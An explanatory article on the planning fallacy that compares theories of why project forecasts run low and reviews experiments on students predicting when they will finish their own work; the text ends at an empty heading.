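# The planning fallacy: why projects are underestimated, and what planning in detail and reference class forecasting do about it

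## What the planning fallacy is and how it is measured

The planning fallacy is making an optimistic forecast for one's own project despite knowing that similar projects have usually taken longer or cost more. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1977. Psychologists have since studied it in students with essays due, and other researchers have looked for it in records of software, road and rail projects. Most find that large projects tend to take longer or cost more than forecast, but they disagree about why, and about whether planning a project in more detail makes the forecast better or worse.

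Kahneman's own example comes from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. He recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long they would need to submit a finished draft. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Next he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average.

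The team carried on anyway. In Kahneman and Lovallo's (1993) version in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, the members "quietly dropped" Fox's forecast from discussion. They finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

Fox is the clearest instance of the fallacy. He knew how earlier teams had done, but he had not connected this with his own estimate until Kahneman asked, and that estimate fell within the same range as everyone else's. The others' forecasts were also too low, but they did not know about the earlier teams. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke, and does not count it as evidence for Fox's way of forecasting.

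### The original definition

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department that they published in a management-science series in 1979. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own schedules, and they noted a similar bias in engineers' forecasts of repair times at power stations. They wrote that wishful thinking explains some of this, but that the error is common even when people are penalized for underestimating. They attributed it mainly to the neglect of a certain kind of information.

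Singular information is evidence about the particular case, while distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out, including how widely the outcomes varied. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Distributional information is not the same as a prior probability in Bayesian statistics. A prior is whatever a person believes before seeing further evidence, whereas information is singular or distributional because of what it is about, regardless of when it arrives.

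Some forecasters have almost no distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky's examples were forecasts of the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and of the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They objected that people also rely on singular information when they have distributional information, even if the singular information is scanty and unreliable.

A planner who forecasts from the steps and features of the project at hand is taking what Kahneman and Tversky called the internal approach, and what Kahneman later called the inside view. The external approach, or outside view, treats the project as one of many and asks how long such projects usually last. The planner does not have to work out how the plan will fail, which is an advantage because a project can be late for many reasons, each unlikely on its own. The correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed also uses what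 the planner knows about his own case. He starts from the average of similar cases and moves some way towards his own estimate, going further where such estimates have proved reliable.

Anything that makes a project look like the only one of its kind encourages the inside view. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, gives the example of California's high-speed railway. Its planners can truthfully call the project unique because California has never built one, but other places have built dozens. The wording of a question can also encourage the inside view. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that an expert asked what a new product will cost is likely to break the cost into components, whereas one asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget is likely to think of other products and their overruns.

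### The wider definition

In 2003 the management scholar Dan Lovallo and Kahneman broadened the term. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, reports in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2012) that their version covers people's tendency to underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of what they plan to do, and to overestimate the benefits. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed calling this the "planning fallacy writ large" to distinguish it from the original idea, which Flyvbjerg says concerned only completion times. His account of the original is a little too narrow, since Kahneman and Tversky also mentioned underestimated costs in their original description.

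Another difference between the definitions is less obvious but matters more for interpreting the evidence. The wider definition applies to any optimistic planner with a low budget, regardless of what they knew about earlier projects. The original definition requires more than a low forecast. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) point out in *Time Predictions* that a forecast can be too low because of ignorance, a calculation error or bad luck, without any optimism.

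To identify the fallacy in the original sense, a researcher therefore needs a person's prediction, their account of how long similar tasks took before, and the actual result. The psychologist Roger Buehler, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes studies of this design as the best evidence. Typically, the students in them say that they finished past assignments close to the deadline, predict that they will finish the next one well ahead of it, and then finish close to the deadline again. Records of finished projects seldom include people's accounts of how long earlier tasks took. They give an estimate and an outcome, and the planning fallacy is only one of several possible explanations for a gap between the two.

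### Four quantities that people forecast

"How long will it take?" is an ambiguous question. Suppose two technical writers produce a manual in between other jobs. Each writer's time on the task is 30 hours, so the work effort is 60 person-hours. The completion date is the end of the sixth week, when they deliver the manual. The cost is 60 hours' pay plus whatever they spend on illustrations and printing.

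A forecast of a project's completion date, effort and cost can be right about one and badly wrong about another. If an urgent job takes the writers away for a fortnight, the manual is late but takes no more hours of work. If the printer raises his prices, the manual goes over budget but is still on time. If the manager brings in a third writer, the manual may be finished on time but take more hours of work.

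In *Backward planning*, a study of whether people predict better when they plan from the end to the beginning, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the time they finish it. The finishing time depends on interruptions, competing demands and procrastination as well as on the work. They report that earlier research found more optimistic bias in predictions of finishing time than of working time. So a study in which people estimate their working hours fairly well does not contradict one in which they finish later than they predicted.

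### Overrun, baseline, bias and accuracy

An overrun is the difference between the actual figure and the estimate, divided by the estimate:

$$\text{overrun} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{estimate}}{\text{estimate}}$$

Kahneman's team expected to need about two years and took eight, an overrun of 300 percent. The overrun would have been 14 percent if they had adopted the lower end of Fox's range, seven years, and they would have finished 20 percent early if they had adopted the upper end, ten years.

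The estimate in the formula is the baseline, and a large project has several possible baselines because planners revise their figures as the design advances. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) use the estimate at the decision to build, because the information decision-makers had then shows whether their decision was an informed one. The managers of two Scandinavian crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, objected. They wanted to use a later budget, which was set after the project companies had assumed responsibility and included design changes that politicians had approved.

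Neither side seems simply wrong, since the early baseline tests the decision to build and the late one the project's managers. But the choice of baseline can change the reported overrun a good deal, and two studies with different baselines are not measuring the same thing. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes that decision-makers often settle on a project informally before they formally approve it, which makes even the decision to build hard to date.

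Bias is the average of the errors in a set of forecasts with their signs kept, so overruns and underruns cancel. Accuracy is the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. Suppose two jobs are each estimated at 100 hours, and one takes 60 hours and the other 140. The overruns are −40 and +40 percent. The bias is zero, but the average error is 40 percent, so the forecasts are of little use for planning around either job. Now suppose both jobs take 120 hours. The bias and the average error are both 20 percent, and the forecaster can remove both by adding a fifth to every estimate. The same correction would not help with the first pair, because one estimate was too high and the other too low.

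Average overruns also need care because a job can't take less than no time, but there is no limit to how long it can take. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's example, a task estimated at two hours can take six hours more than that but not six hours less. A few very large overruns can therefore raise the mean overrun far above the median, or middle, overrun.

### Knowable complexity

Kahneman gives two kinds of reason for his team's error. First, they extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were easier than the rest. Second, divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies delayed them. The team could have checked their detailed outline for remaining chapters that looked hard, but they had no way to include a particular divorce in the schedule.

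The first kind of difficulty is knowable complexity, which planners could have identified before the start with information they had or could get. Since more effort can yield more information, the boundary of this category depends on how much effort one expects of planners. For example, a tunnel builder can always drill another test hole, but at some point he stops. If he then hits bad rock between two holes, whether he could have foreseen it depends on how much drilling one thinks he should have paid for.

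The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, says the root cause of overruns is that planners underestimate or ignore risks and fail to prepare for them. Funders, owners and builders tend to blame unforeseen ground conditions, complexity, design changes, weather and late permits, and the report accepts that all of these contribute. Its explanation has some merit, but planners can prepare for events they cannot foresee. A planner may not know which month will bring storms but still know, from other projects, roughly how much delay storms cause. Flyvbjerg argues more generally that the outcomes of finished projects already include the effects of whatever went wrong, so the outside view can allow for events that nobody could have predicted by studying the plan.

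Kahneman and Tversky warned that hindsight leads experts to overestimate how predictable outcomes were. A fair judgment of an estimate therefore has to be based on the information the planners had, or could reasonably have got, when they made it.

Planners can deal with knowable complexity beforehand in several ways. Unpacking means listing the parts of a task and then estimating the whole. Kahneman's team might have listed the remaining chapters, trial lessons and ministry reviews before each member estimated the total time. Decomposition means estimating each part separately, such as the weeks needed for each chapter or review, and adding the estimates. Front-end planning means defining the scope, design and risks before anyone approves the project for detailed design or construction. For the textbook, the team might have drafted one of the hard chapters or asked the ministry how its approvals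 worked.

Unlike the other two methods, front-end planning can bring in facts that nobody on the team has yet. Someone who makes a list is mostly arranging what they already know. Front-end planning also costs money and takes time. Because of these differences, a good result from one method is weak evidence for another.

### Does more detail help?

Kahneman and Tversky warned that "detailed acquaintance" with a project, or deep involvement in it, can hide how much past outcomes matter to it. A planner who studies a project closely sees more of what is special about it, and the record of other projects comes to seem irrelevant. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, went further and called a focus on inside details "the road to inaccuracy".

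People who work on projects tend to explain the errors differently. Flyvbjerg reports that when researchers ask forecasters why their figures were wrong, the forecasters mention deliberate misrepresentation, scope changes, complexity and unexpected conditions underground, but do not name optimism as a main cause. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of proposed explanations, reports research that lists incomplete estimates, price rises and changes to the projects as common causes of underestimated costs. If incomplete estimates are the problem, planners knew too little about their own projects and need to find out more. Such explanations are not strong evidence by themselves, because a forecaster who was unknowingly optimistic would be unlikely to name optimism as the cause.

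The two accounts can both be true of the same planner. As he plans in detail, he may discover work he had forgotten, which raises his estimate, but also grow more confident that his project will escape what happened to the others. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a student writing a list and a company that spends a year drilling test holes.

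## Theories of why plans come out too low

Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on planners' neglect of how similar projects turned out. That explains why a forecast might be wrong, but not why it should be too low, since someone who ignores past projects could just as easily allow too much time as too little. Researchers have proposed at least seven further mechanisms that would lower estimates. Several are mistakes of arithmetic or memory. Others involve wishful thinking or lying, and one would make plans come out too low even if nobody's estimates were biased. The theories also differ on whether examining a project more closely would improve the forecast.

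### Many small risks

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather and so on. Each of these disturbances is unlikely, but there is a good chance that at least one will happen. If a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each 95 percent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. With twenty such conditions, the chance is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. A planner who considers the twenty conditions separately will find each safe enough to assume, but the project will probably be late.

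These figures hold only if the conditions are independent. If a wet spring can both delay deliveries and flood the foundations, everything goes right more often than multiplying the probabilities would imply, but problems tend to occur together.

Planners know that something may go wrong, and many add a margin for it. Kahneman and Tversky thought these margins were rarely adequate because of anchoring. People who start from a number and adjust it tend to adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, participants spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

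Psychologists have several explanations for why estimates stay close to the figure people start from. People may adjust that figure only until it seems reasonable, which leaves them at the edge of the reasonable range nearest to where they started. Or the first figure may make people think of things consistent with it, so that someone who begins with "six weeks" imagines a job that goes smoothly. A planner's first figure is often the time the work takes if nothing goes wrong, so either process leaves the final estimate too close to the best case.

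A small margin can also help less than a planner expects. Suppose that the project with ten conditions takes 40 weeks if all goes well, and that each condition that fails adds four weeks. A two-week margin would cover the average delay but leave the chance of finishing on time at 60 percent, because a single failure takes four weeks. A four-week margin raises the chance to 91 percent. With twenty conditions, the planner needs an eight-week margin to get about the same chance.

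Looking more closely at a project helps if the planner lists the conditions the plan depends on, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. The forecast will then be right except for anything the list leaves out. But a planner who only reads through the list may be reassured by how unlikely each problem is.

### Adding up the most likely times

Even a planner who knows exactly how long each task might take can get the total wrong. Suppose that a task takes 8 days with a probability of 50 percent, 12 days with a probability of 30 percent and 30 days with a probability of 20 percent. The most likely duration is 8 days. The expected value, meaning the average over a large number of such tasks, is

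$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 30 = 13.6 \text{ days}$$

If a project consists of five of these tasks in a row, the most likely values add up to 40 days and the expected values to 68. The 40-day total is a very poor forecast. The project can't take less than 40 days, and it takes exactly 40 only if all five tasks go well, which has about a 3 percent chance if they are independent. The most likely total is 66 days.

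The gap arises because the durations are skewed, with the bad outcomes much further from the most likely one than the good outcomes. If the task took 4, 8 or 12 days, with 4 and 12 equally likely, the most likely and expected values would both be 8, and the planner would get the same total by adding either one.

Expected values add up correctly whether or not the tasks are independent, but their sum is not a safe deadline to promise. In the example, 68 days is enough only 54 percent of the time, while 88 days is enough 88 percent of the time.

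It is debatable whether this counts as optimism, since a person who gives 8 days for one task is giving the answer most likely to be exactly right. Adding five such answers together, however, gives too low a total, so this theory implies that splitting a project into tasks can make its estimate worse. A builder with long experience of the whole job would say its most likely duration is 66 days, but would arrive at 40 by splitting it into five tasks. Splitting avoids this error only if the estimate for each task accounts for its risk of running long.

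### Forgotten parts

A planner also can't add up tasks he hasn't thought of. One explanation for why he misses some comes from support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed to describe how people judge probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas explain it in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* with the example of death from disease. When people are asked how probable that is, they think of a few typical diseases, such as cancer and heart attacks, and judge by how strong the evidence for those seems. If the question instead mentions diabetes, influenza, pneumonia "or any other disease", it may remind them of causes they would have overlooked, and they give a higher probability, although the two questions mean the same thing.

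The theory has a simple formal statement. Let $s(A)$ be the support, or strength of evidence, that a person finds for a hypothesis $A$, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be two parts that together make up $A$. Then, in the version by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky,

$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

The left-hand inequality means that naming the parts never lowers the judgment of the whole and may raise it. The right-hand one means that judging the parts separately and adding the results gives a total at least as high as the judgment of the whole with its parts named.

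Justin Kruger and Matt Evans applied the idea to durations in 2004. They proposed that people asked how long a large task will take don't naturally divide it finely enough, so they leave out the time for some of its parts. If so, unpacking (listing the parts before estimating the whole) should lengthen the estimate, and decomposition should lengthen it at least as much. This theory favours planning in detail more than any other here. But a longer estimate is better only if the first was too short, so unpacking would make estimates less accurate for people who had already allowed plenty of time.

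On a rival view, listing a task's parts does not reliably lengthen time estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from disease to be less probable when "disease" was unpacked into pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. They proposed that people focus on the listed items, such as cirrhosis, which kills relatively few, and give too little thought to "any other disease".

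Hadjichristidis and colleagues applied this to tasks. Listing typical parts of a task, which the planner would have thought of anyway, should leave the estimate unchanged. Listing unusual parts should raise the estimate if they look slow and lower it if they look quick. The researchers also expected an unusual early step to lengthen the estimate and an unusual late step to shorten it, because people imagine future activities more fully than past ones. In their example, a person who imagines taking off his running clothes before a date has nearly all the preparations ahead of him, whereas one who imagines putting on his chosen outfit has nearly all of them behind him. Their own experiments broadly supported these predictions.

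On the first view, a list works because it reminds people of forgotten work, and on the second, because of what it draws their attention to. On either view, listing the slow and easily forgotten parts is much more likely to lengthen an estimate than listing the obvious steps.

### Misremembered durations

Planners may also remember earlier work as having taken less time than it did. The psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in 2005 that this explains much underestimation. In their account, planners rely on these mistaken memories, whereas Kahneman and Tversky held that planners have useful memories of past tasks but neglect them.

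In *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014), Roy proposes that planners start from a general impression, formed from experience, of how long such tasks take, and adjust it for the task at hand. If the impression is too low, the forecast will be too low, even if the planner is not optimistic about the future. Roy suggests that features of a task, such as its length and familiarity, may distort the impression by changing how much attention people pay to the task or how much of it they store in memory. People who know a task well often underestimate its duration more than people who know it less well.

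If people underestimate tasks because they misremember how long earlier ones took, errors in memory and prediction should go together. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between one and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate the length of long ones, both in memory and in prediction. Optimism alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because an optimist should underestimate short tasks too. But the results don't show that the memories caused the predictions, since a general difficulty in judging durations could have distorted both.

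The better evidence comes from changing what people believe about the past. In Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld's *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, college students counted paper or wrote essays. Before the students predicted how long a task would take, the researchers told them how long they had taken on a similar one, and their predictions became more accurate. But Kahneman and Tversky would have expected the same result, because the feedback could have helped either by correcting students' memories or by drawing their attention to times they had remembered but ignored. A better test would be to have people recall their past times without correcting them, which should help if they had been neglecting accurate memories but do little if the memories were wrong.

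Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler published a critical comment on the 2005 article, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie replied that memory bias could coexist with the planning fallacy. It probably has to, because memory bias can't explain why students' predictions are more optimistic than their own accounts of past assignments, or why Seymour Fox's forecast for Kahneman's textbook was far shorter than the times he recalled for other teams. The memory account seems more plausible for hours of work, which few people write down, than for finishing dates, which people can compare with a deadline.

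Roy worries that blaming "optimism" keeps people from looking for the real cause of their missed forecasts. They often say they were too optimistic, and they don't much mind, because they think optimism is good and even that they should have more of it. If the cause is memory, studying the new project won't help much, because the planner will estimate how long each step will take from the same faulty memories unless he has a record of actual times.

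People overestimate very short tasks, so splitting a job into pieces of a minute or so should raise the total estimate. However, Roy and Christenfeld's tasks lasted 15 minutes at most, and planners don't divide large projects such as railways into one-minute steps.

### Wishful thinking and the uses of optimism

Someone who hopes to finish by Friday can usually find reasons to expect it, such as two free evenings, a good start, or a colleague's offer to help. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It differs from lying because the person believes his conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky objected that people underestimate even when they are penalized for it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a penalty for missing the promised date gives people a reason to want the work to go fast as well as a reason to forecast carefully.

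Experiments with money can separate these two motives. Byram (1997) had people look at the instructions for an origami figure, predict how long they would take to fold it, and then fold it. He offered half of them up to $4 depending on their speed and the other half a flat $3. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008), in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, report that people offered the speed bonus predicted 6.7 minutes on average and the others predicted 10.1, but both groups took 9.8.

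They also describe an experiment by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) in which some students could earn money for accurately predicting how long they would take to solve anagrams. These students predicted 5.8 minutes and took 5.5, while those without the incentive predicted 4.1 and took 5.4. Paying for accuracy may just make people think harder, which could correct almost any kind of mistake. The effect of the speed bonus is much harder to explain without wishful thinking.

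Brunnermeier and colleagues ask whether some optimism might be worth having. In their model, a person divides a job between two periods. The burden of working $w$ hours is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which grows faster than the hours do, so he is best off spreading the work evenly. In the first period he feels the burden of his current work and dreads the work he expects to do in the second. If he believes that little work remains, he is happier now, but he also does less now and leaves more for later.

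Take a job that in fact needs 30 hours in each of two weeks. Suppose also that once the first week is over, the person no longer cares about the work he did in it. The optimal belief in the model is then that the second week's share needs only a third of what it really needs:

| | Realistic belief | Optimal belief |
|---|---|---|
| Hours he thinks the second share needs | 30 | 10 |
| Hours he works in week 1 | 30 | 20 |
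| Hours he works in week 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Burden he feels in week 1, including dread | 900 | 400 |
| Burden he feels in week 2 | 450 | 800 |
| Average of the two weeks | 675 | 600 |

The optimist thinks the whole job needs 40 hours, so he does 20 in the first week and has an unpleasant surprise in the second. On average he still feels better than the realist. More generally, if $\delta$ is the weight he gives to past work (from 0 to 1) and each share really needs $\eta$ hours, the best belief about the second share is

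$$\frac{1-\delta}{3+\delta}\,\eta$$

which is always less than $\eta$. The reason some optimism always pays in this model is that the first bit of it is almost free. If the realist moves one hour from the first week to the second, the real burden of the two weeks rises from 900 to 901, while the burden he feels in the first week falls from 900 to 841.

In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (2016), Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker further developed the model's predictions about incentives and deadlines. Rewards for speed should increase optimism and rewards for accuracy should reduce it, as in the origami and anagram experiments. A person may also set himself a deadline for part of the work. Once the deadline forces him to do enough in the first week, believing that the rest is easy no longer does him much harm, so he can become more optimistic. But the model predicts that he will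 choose a looser deadline than an outsider concerned only with the work would set. In experiments by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, people with three papers or three proofreading exercises to finish chose early deadlines for themselves. These improved their performance, though evenly spaced deadlines set by the experimenters improved it more.

The model fits the experiments well, but most of them were done before it was proposed, and it is easier to fit known results than to predict new ones. The prediction that people become more optimistic after setting themselves a deadline is a better test. The economists also don't explain how people would come to hold the beliefs that suit them best, since they could hardly work out the true figure first and then forget it.

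Many economists instead explain procrastination by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present, which leads people to put off work even if they know how long it will take. Learning about their own past choices should correct people's over-optimistic beliefs but should not make them less impatient. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) describes an experiment based on this difference. Its results ruled out present bias as the only reason people depart from their plans and were consistent with over-optimism about future demands on their time.

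If planners believe what they want to believe, more detail may only give them more reasons for optimism, though this depends largely on the kind of detail. In the economic model, people can believe only in outcomes that could really happen. A test hole that hits bad rock rules out the easy outcome, but a list of steps leaves it possible, so the planner can go on expecting it.

### Deliberate understatement

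The theories so far assume that planners believe their own forecasts. In strategic misrepresentation, planners expect one cost but state a lower one to win approval. Flyvbjerg is the best-known advocate of this explanation for large public works.

Suppose a bridge would be worth 100 million to a town, and its promoter privately expects it to cost 120 million. If he says so, the town will refuse, so he says 90 million and the town agrees. By the time the town learns the true cost, it has spent 60 million and needs another 60 million to finish. It can't get the first 60 million back, and spending another 60 million to get a bridge worth 100 million is worthwhile, so it finishes the bridge and ends up 20 million worse off than if it had never started.

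Understating the cost works only if the promoter gains from approval and escapes most of the cost of the overrun, and the town cannot cheaply check his figure or stop the project once it has begun. Competition can spread the practice to people who would rather be honest. If every promoter takes a fifth off his true figure and the ministry that pays them knows it, the ministry will add a quarter to every figure to get back to the truth. An honest promoter's project then looks a quarter more expensive than it is, so he has to understate his costs as well or lose the contract.

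A lying promoter and an optimistic one can publish the same low figure and overrun by the same amount. Telling them apart requires knowing what they privately expected, which project records rarely show. Still, the two explanations have different implications for planning. If the promoter is lying, more study would improve his private estimate without changing the one he publishes, and a thick report might even make the false figure more convincing. More study would help only if outsiders could use the details to expose him, or if he had to pay for the overrun himself. Lying also doesn't explain why someone working alone on a task, with nobody to persuade, would underestimate it.

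### Choosing the lowest estimate

Overruns can also arise when every estimate is honest and, on average, correct. Suppose that two projects would each cost exactly 100. Each has its own independent estimate, which is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. A buyer who wants only one of the projects picks the one with the lower estimate (either will do if they are equal). Of the nine equally likely pairs of estimates, five have a lower figure of 80, three have 100 and one has 120. The average accepted estimate is therefore

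$$\frac{5 \times 80 + 3 \times 100 + 1 \times 120}{9} \approx 91$$

The project still costs 100, so the average overrun is 12 percent, even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. With three projects to choose from, the average accepted estimate falls to about 87, and with ten it is barely above 80. This selection effect is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

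Regression towards the mean also helps explain why the lowest estimate tends to be too low. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the effect with companies. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will on average have somewhat disappointing results this year, because part of last year's success was luck. In the same way, the lowest estimate is low partly because its errors happened to fall on the low side.

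The rejected estimates tend to be too high. In the example they average 109, so the rejected project would, on average, have cost less than its estimate. Because rejected projects aren't built, records of finished projects contain the underestimates and leave out many of the overestimates. A researcher could separate selection from bias with the estimates for every proposal and some way of knowing what the rejected ones would have cost, but this information would be hard to get.

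Selection can explain underestimates only when someone chooses among several proposals or can at least reject one, so it can't account for a student who underestimates the only essay he has to write. It also can't produce an overrun larger than the errors in the estimates allow. In the example, that maximum is 25 percent, however many projects the buyer compares.

More detailed planning should reduce this kind of overrun by making estimates less erratic. If better information narrowed the possible estimates to 95, 100 and 105, the average accepted estimate would rise from 91 to 98. In the records, this would look like a reduction in optimism, even though the planners had not been optimistic.

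### Predictions compared

The table assumes that only one mechanism is at work at a time. In a real project several could operate together.

| Mechanism | Source of the low figure | Expected effect of examining the project in more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Combined risks and anchoring | The planner assumes that no unlikely problem will occur, then adds too small a margin | Better forecast if he combines the probabilities; little change if he only lists the risks |
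| Adding most likely times | The sum leaves out rare, long delays | Lower and worse total if he splits the work further, unless he adds expected values |
| Forgotten parts | The planner overlooks some of the work | Higher estimate under support theory; higher, lower or unchanged on the rival view |
| Misremembered durations | The planner recalls past work as shorter than it was | Little change without records of actual times |
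| Wishful thinking | The planner believes what he would like to be true | Little change, unless new facts rule out the easy outcome |
| Strategic misrepresentation | The promoter states less than he expects | Better private estimate; same published figure unless outsiders can check it |
| Selection effect | The buyer picks projects whose estimates happen to be low | Smaller overruns, because estimates vary less |

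## Studies of people predicting their own tasks

Students predicting when they will finish their own work have nobody to deceive and no contract to win, so any optimism in their forecasts is probably sincere. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of such forecasts. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than they expected, and about three quarters on the day of the deadline. The researchers wanted to know why people with such a record keep making optimistic forecasts.

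### Theses and weekly tasks

In the first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. The students predicted as accurately as they could when they would submit. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates, which averaged 55.5 days after the call.

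| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% | 28.2 days |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% | 22.6 days |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% | 23.2 days |

Fewer than half of the students finished even by their worst-case date. The averages also understate how late the students were, because they leave out four who still had not submitted two semesters later.

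The students' best estimates still correlated with their actual times at 0.77, so those who predicted longer times generally took longer. A supervisor could have used the estimates to guess who would finish first, but not to schedule marking.

Replacing the best estimates with the worst-case dates would have cut the average bias from about 22 days to 7, but the average error would have stayed the same. Many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimates, while a few were extremely late. A more pessimistic date improves the forecasts for the late students but worsens them for the punctual ones.

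The second study tested whether students' predictions were only hopes or attempts to impress the interviewer. Each of its 104 students described one piece of schoolwork and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to complete within a week. The researchers told some students that the predictions would be checked against the results, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students predicted 5.8 days for the schoolwork and took 10.7, and predicted 5.0 days for the other tasks and took 9.2. They had been 74 percent certain of finishing the schoolwork on time, but did so in only 37 percent of cases.

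Some of this gap could be a selection effect, because the students chose the tasks themselves and were more likely to list ones they underestimated. The thesis study doesn't have this problem, since every student on the course had to write a thesis.

### What people think about while predicting

In their third study, Buehler and colleagues left 78 students alone with a tape recorder and asked them to say every thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. The students who finished had predicted 6.0 days on average and took 7.1. About 71 percent of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, such as which evening to start, and only 3 percent were about what might go wrong. Seven percent were about past projects, nearly always ones that had gone well.

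These recordings fit Kahneman and Tversky's description of the inside view, but what people say aloud is an incomplete record of what affects their forecasts. The students rarely mentioned their deadlines, for example, yet their predictions correlated strongly with them (0.87). They might also have used their past experience without mentioning it. The recordings don't show whether thinking about the past improves forecasts, because too few students mentioned past experience for the researchers to test this.

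The students then explained why one of their own earlier projects had been late, and why a friend's project had been late. Raters judged that the students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for their friends'. Someone who blames an unproductive weekend on a visit from his in-laws can expect to get everything done next weekend, when they will be away.

A planner who dismisses each late project as an exception is left with a record made up mostly of successes. This could explain why neglecting the past makes forecasts too low, rather than wrong in either direction. However, the students chose which late project to describe, and they may have picked ones that really were exceptional.

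### Connecting the past with the forecast

The fourth study tested whether people forecast better if they think about their past first. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer secretly recorded when they finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group reported how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind.

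A third group did the same and then had to work out when they would finish the tutorial if they finished it as far ahead of the deadline as usual. They also had to describe a plausible way, based on their past experience, that they might finish it at that time. They made their own prediction last.

| | Control | Recalled the past | Recalled and connected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
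| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Average error in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made almost no difference by itself. These students had just written down that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they still predicted they would finish this assignment several days early. Connecting the past with the forecast removed the bias toward early dates, and students became about as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early. Their forecasts were no more accurate, however.

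It isn't clear that thinking about the past was what helped. Only an eighth of the third group mentioned past experience when they listed their thoughts, and students who usually finished later did not reliably predict a later date. Imagining any slower course of events might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no group that did this without also thinking about the past. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that in at least two other studies, having people recall past difficulties or imagine future ones did not improve their forecasts. The 1994 result shows that the bias can disappear, but with only about 40 students in each group, it is not strong evidence for any particular way of removing it.

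The students usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial almost three days early when they had one week and about five days early when they had two. If they had all predicted finishing 1.3 days early, their forecasts would have been about two and a half days too late on average, a larger bias than the control group's. Either they remembered finishing past work later than they actually had, or the one-hour tutorial was unlike their usual assignments, which would make those assignments the wrong reference class.

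Knowing exactly how long a task took before does not always stop people from being too optimistic either. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe their unpublished study in which students predicted how long a Sudoku puzzle would take, tried to solve it and learned their actual time, each day for seven days. One typical student took 19 minutes on the first day, failed on the second, and then took 27, 18 and 26 minutes. He predicted no more than 17 minutes for any of those five days. On the sixth day he took only 15 minutes, and he lowered his next forecast to 13.

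Many of the other students also expected to do at least as well as they ever had. Faulty memory can hardly explain this, since they had only just learned their times.

### Predicting for someone else

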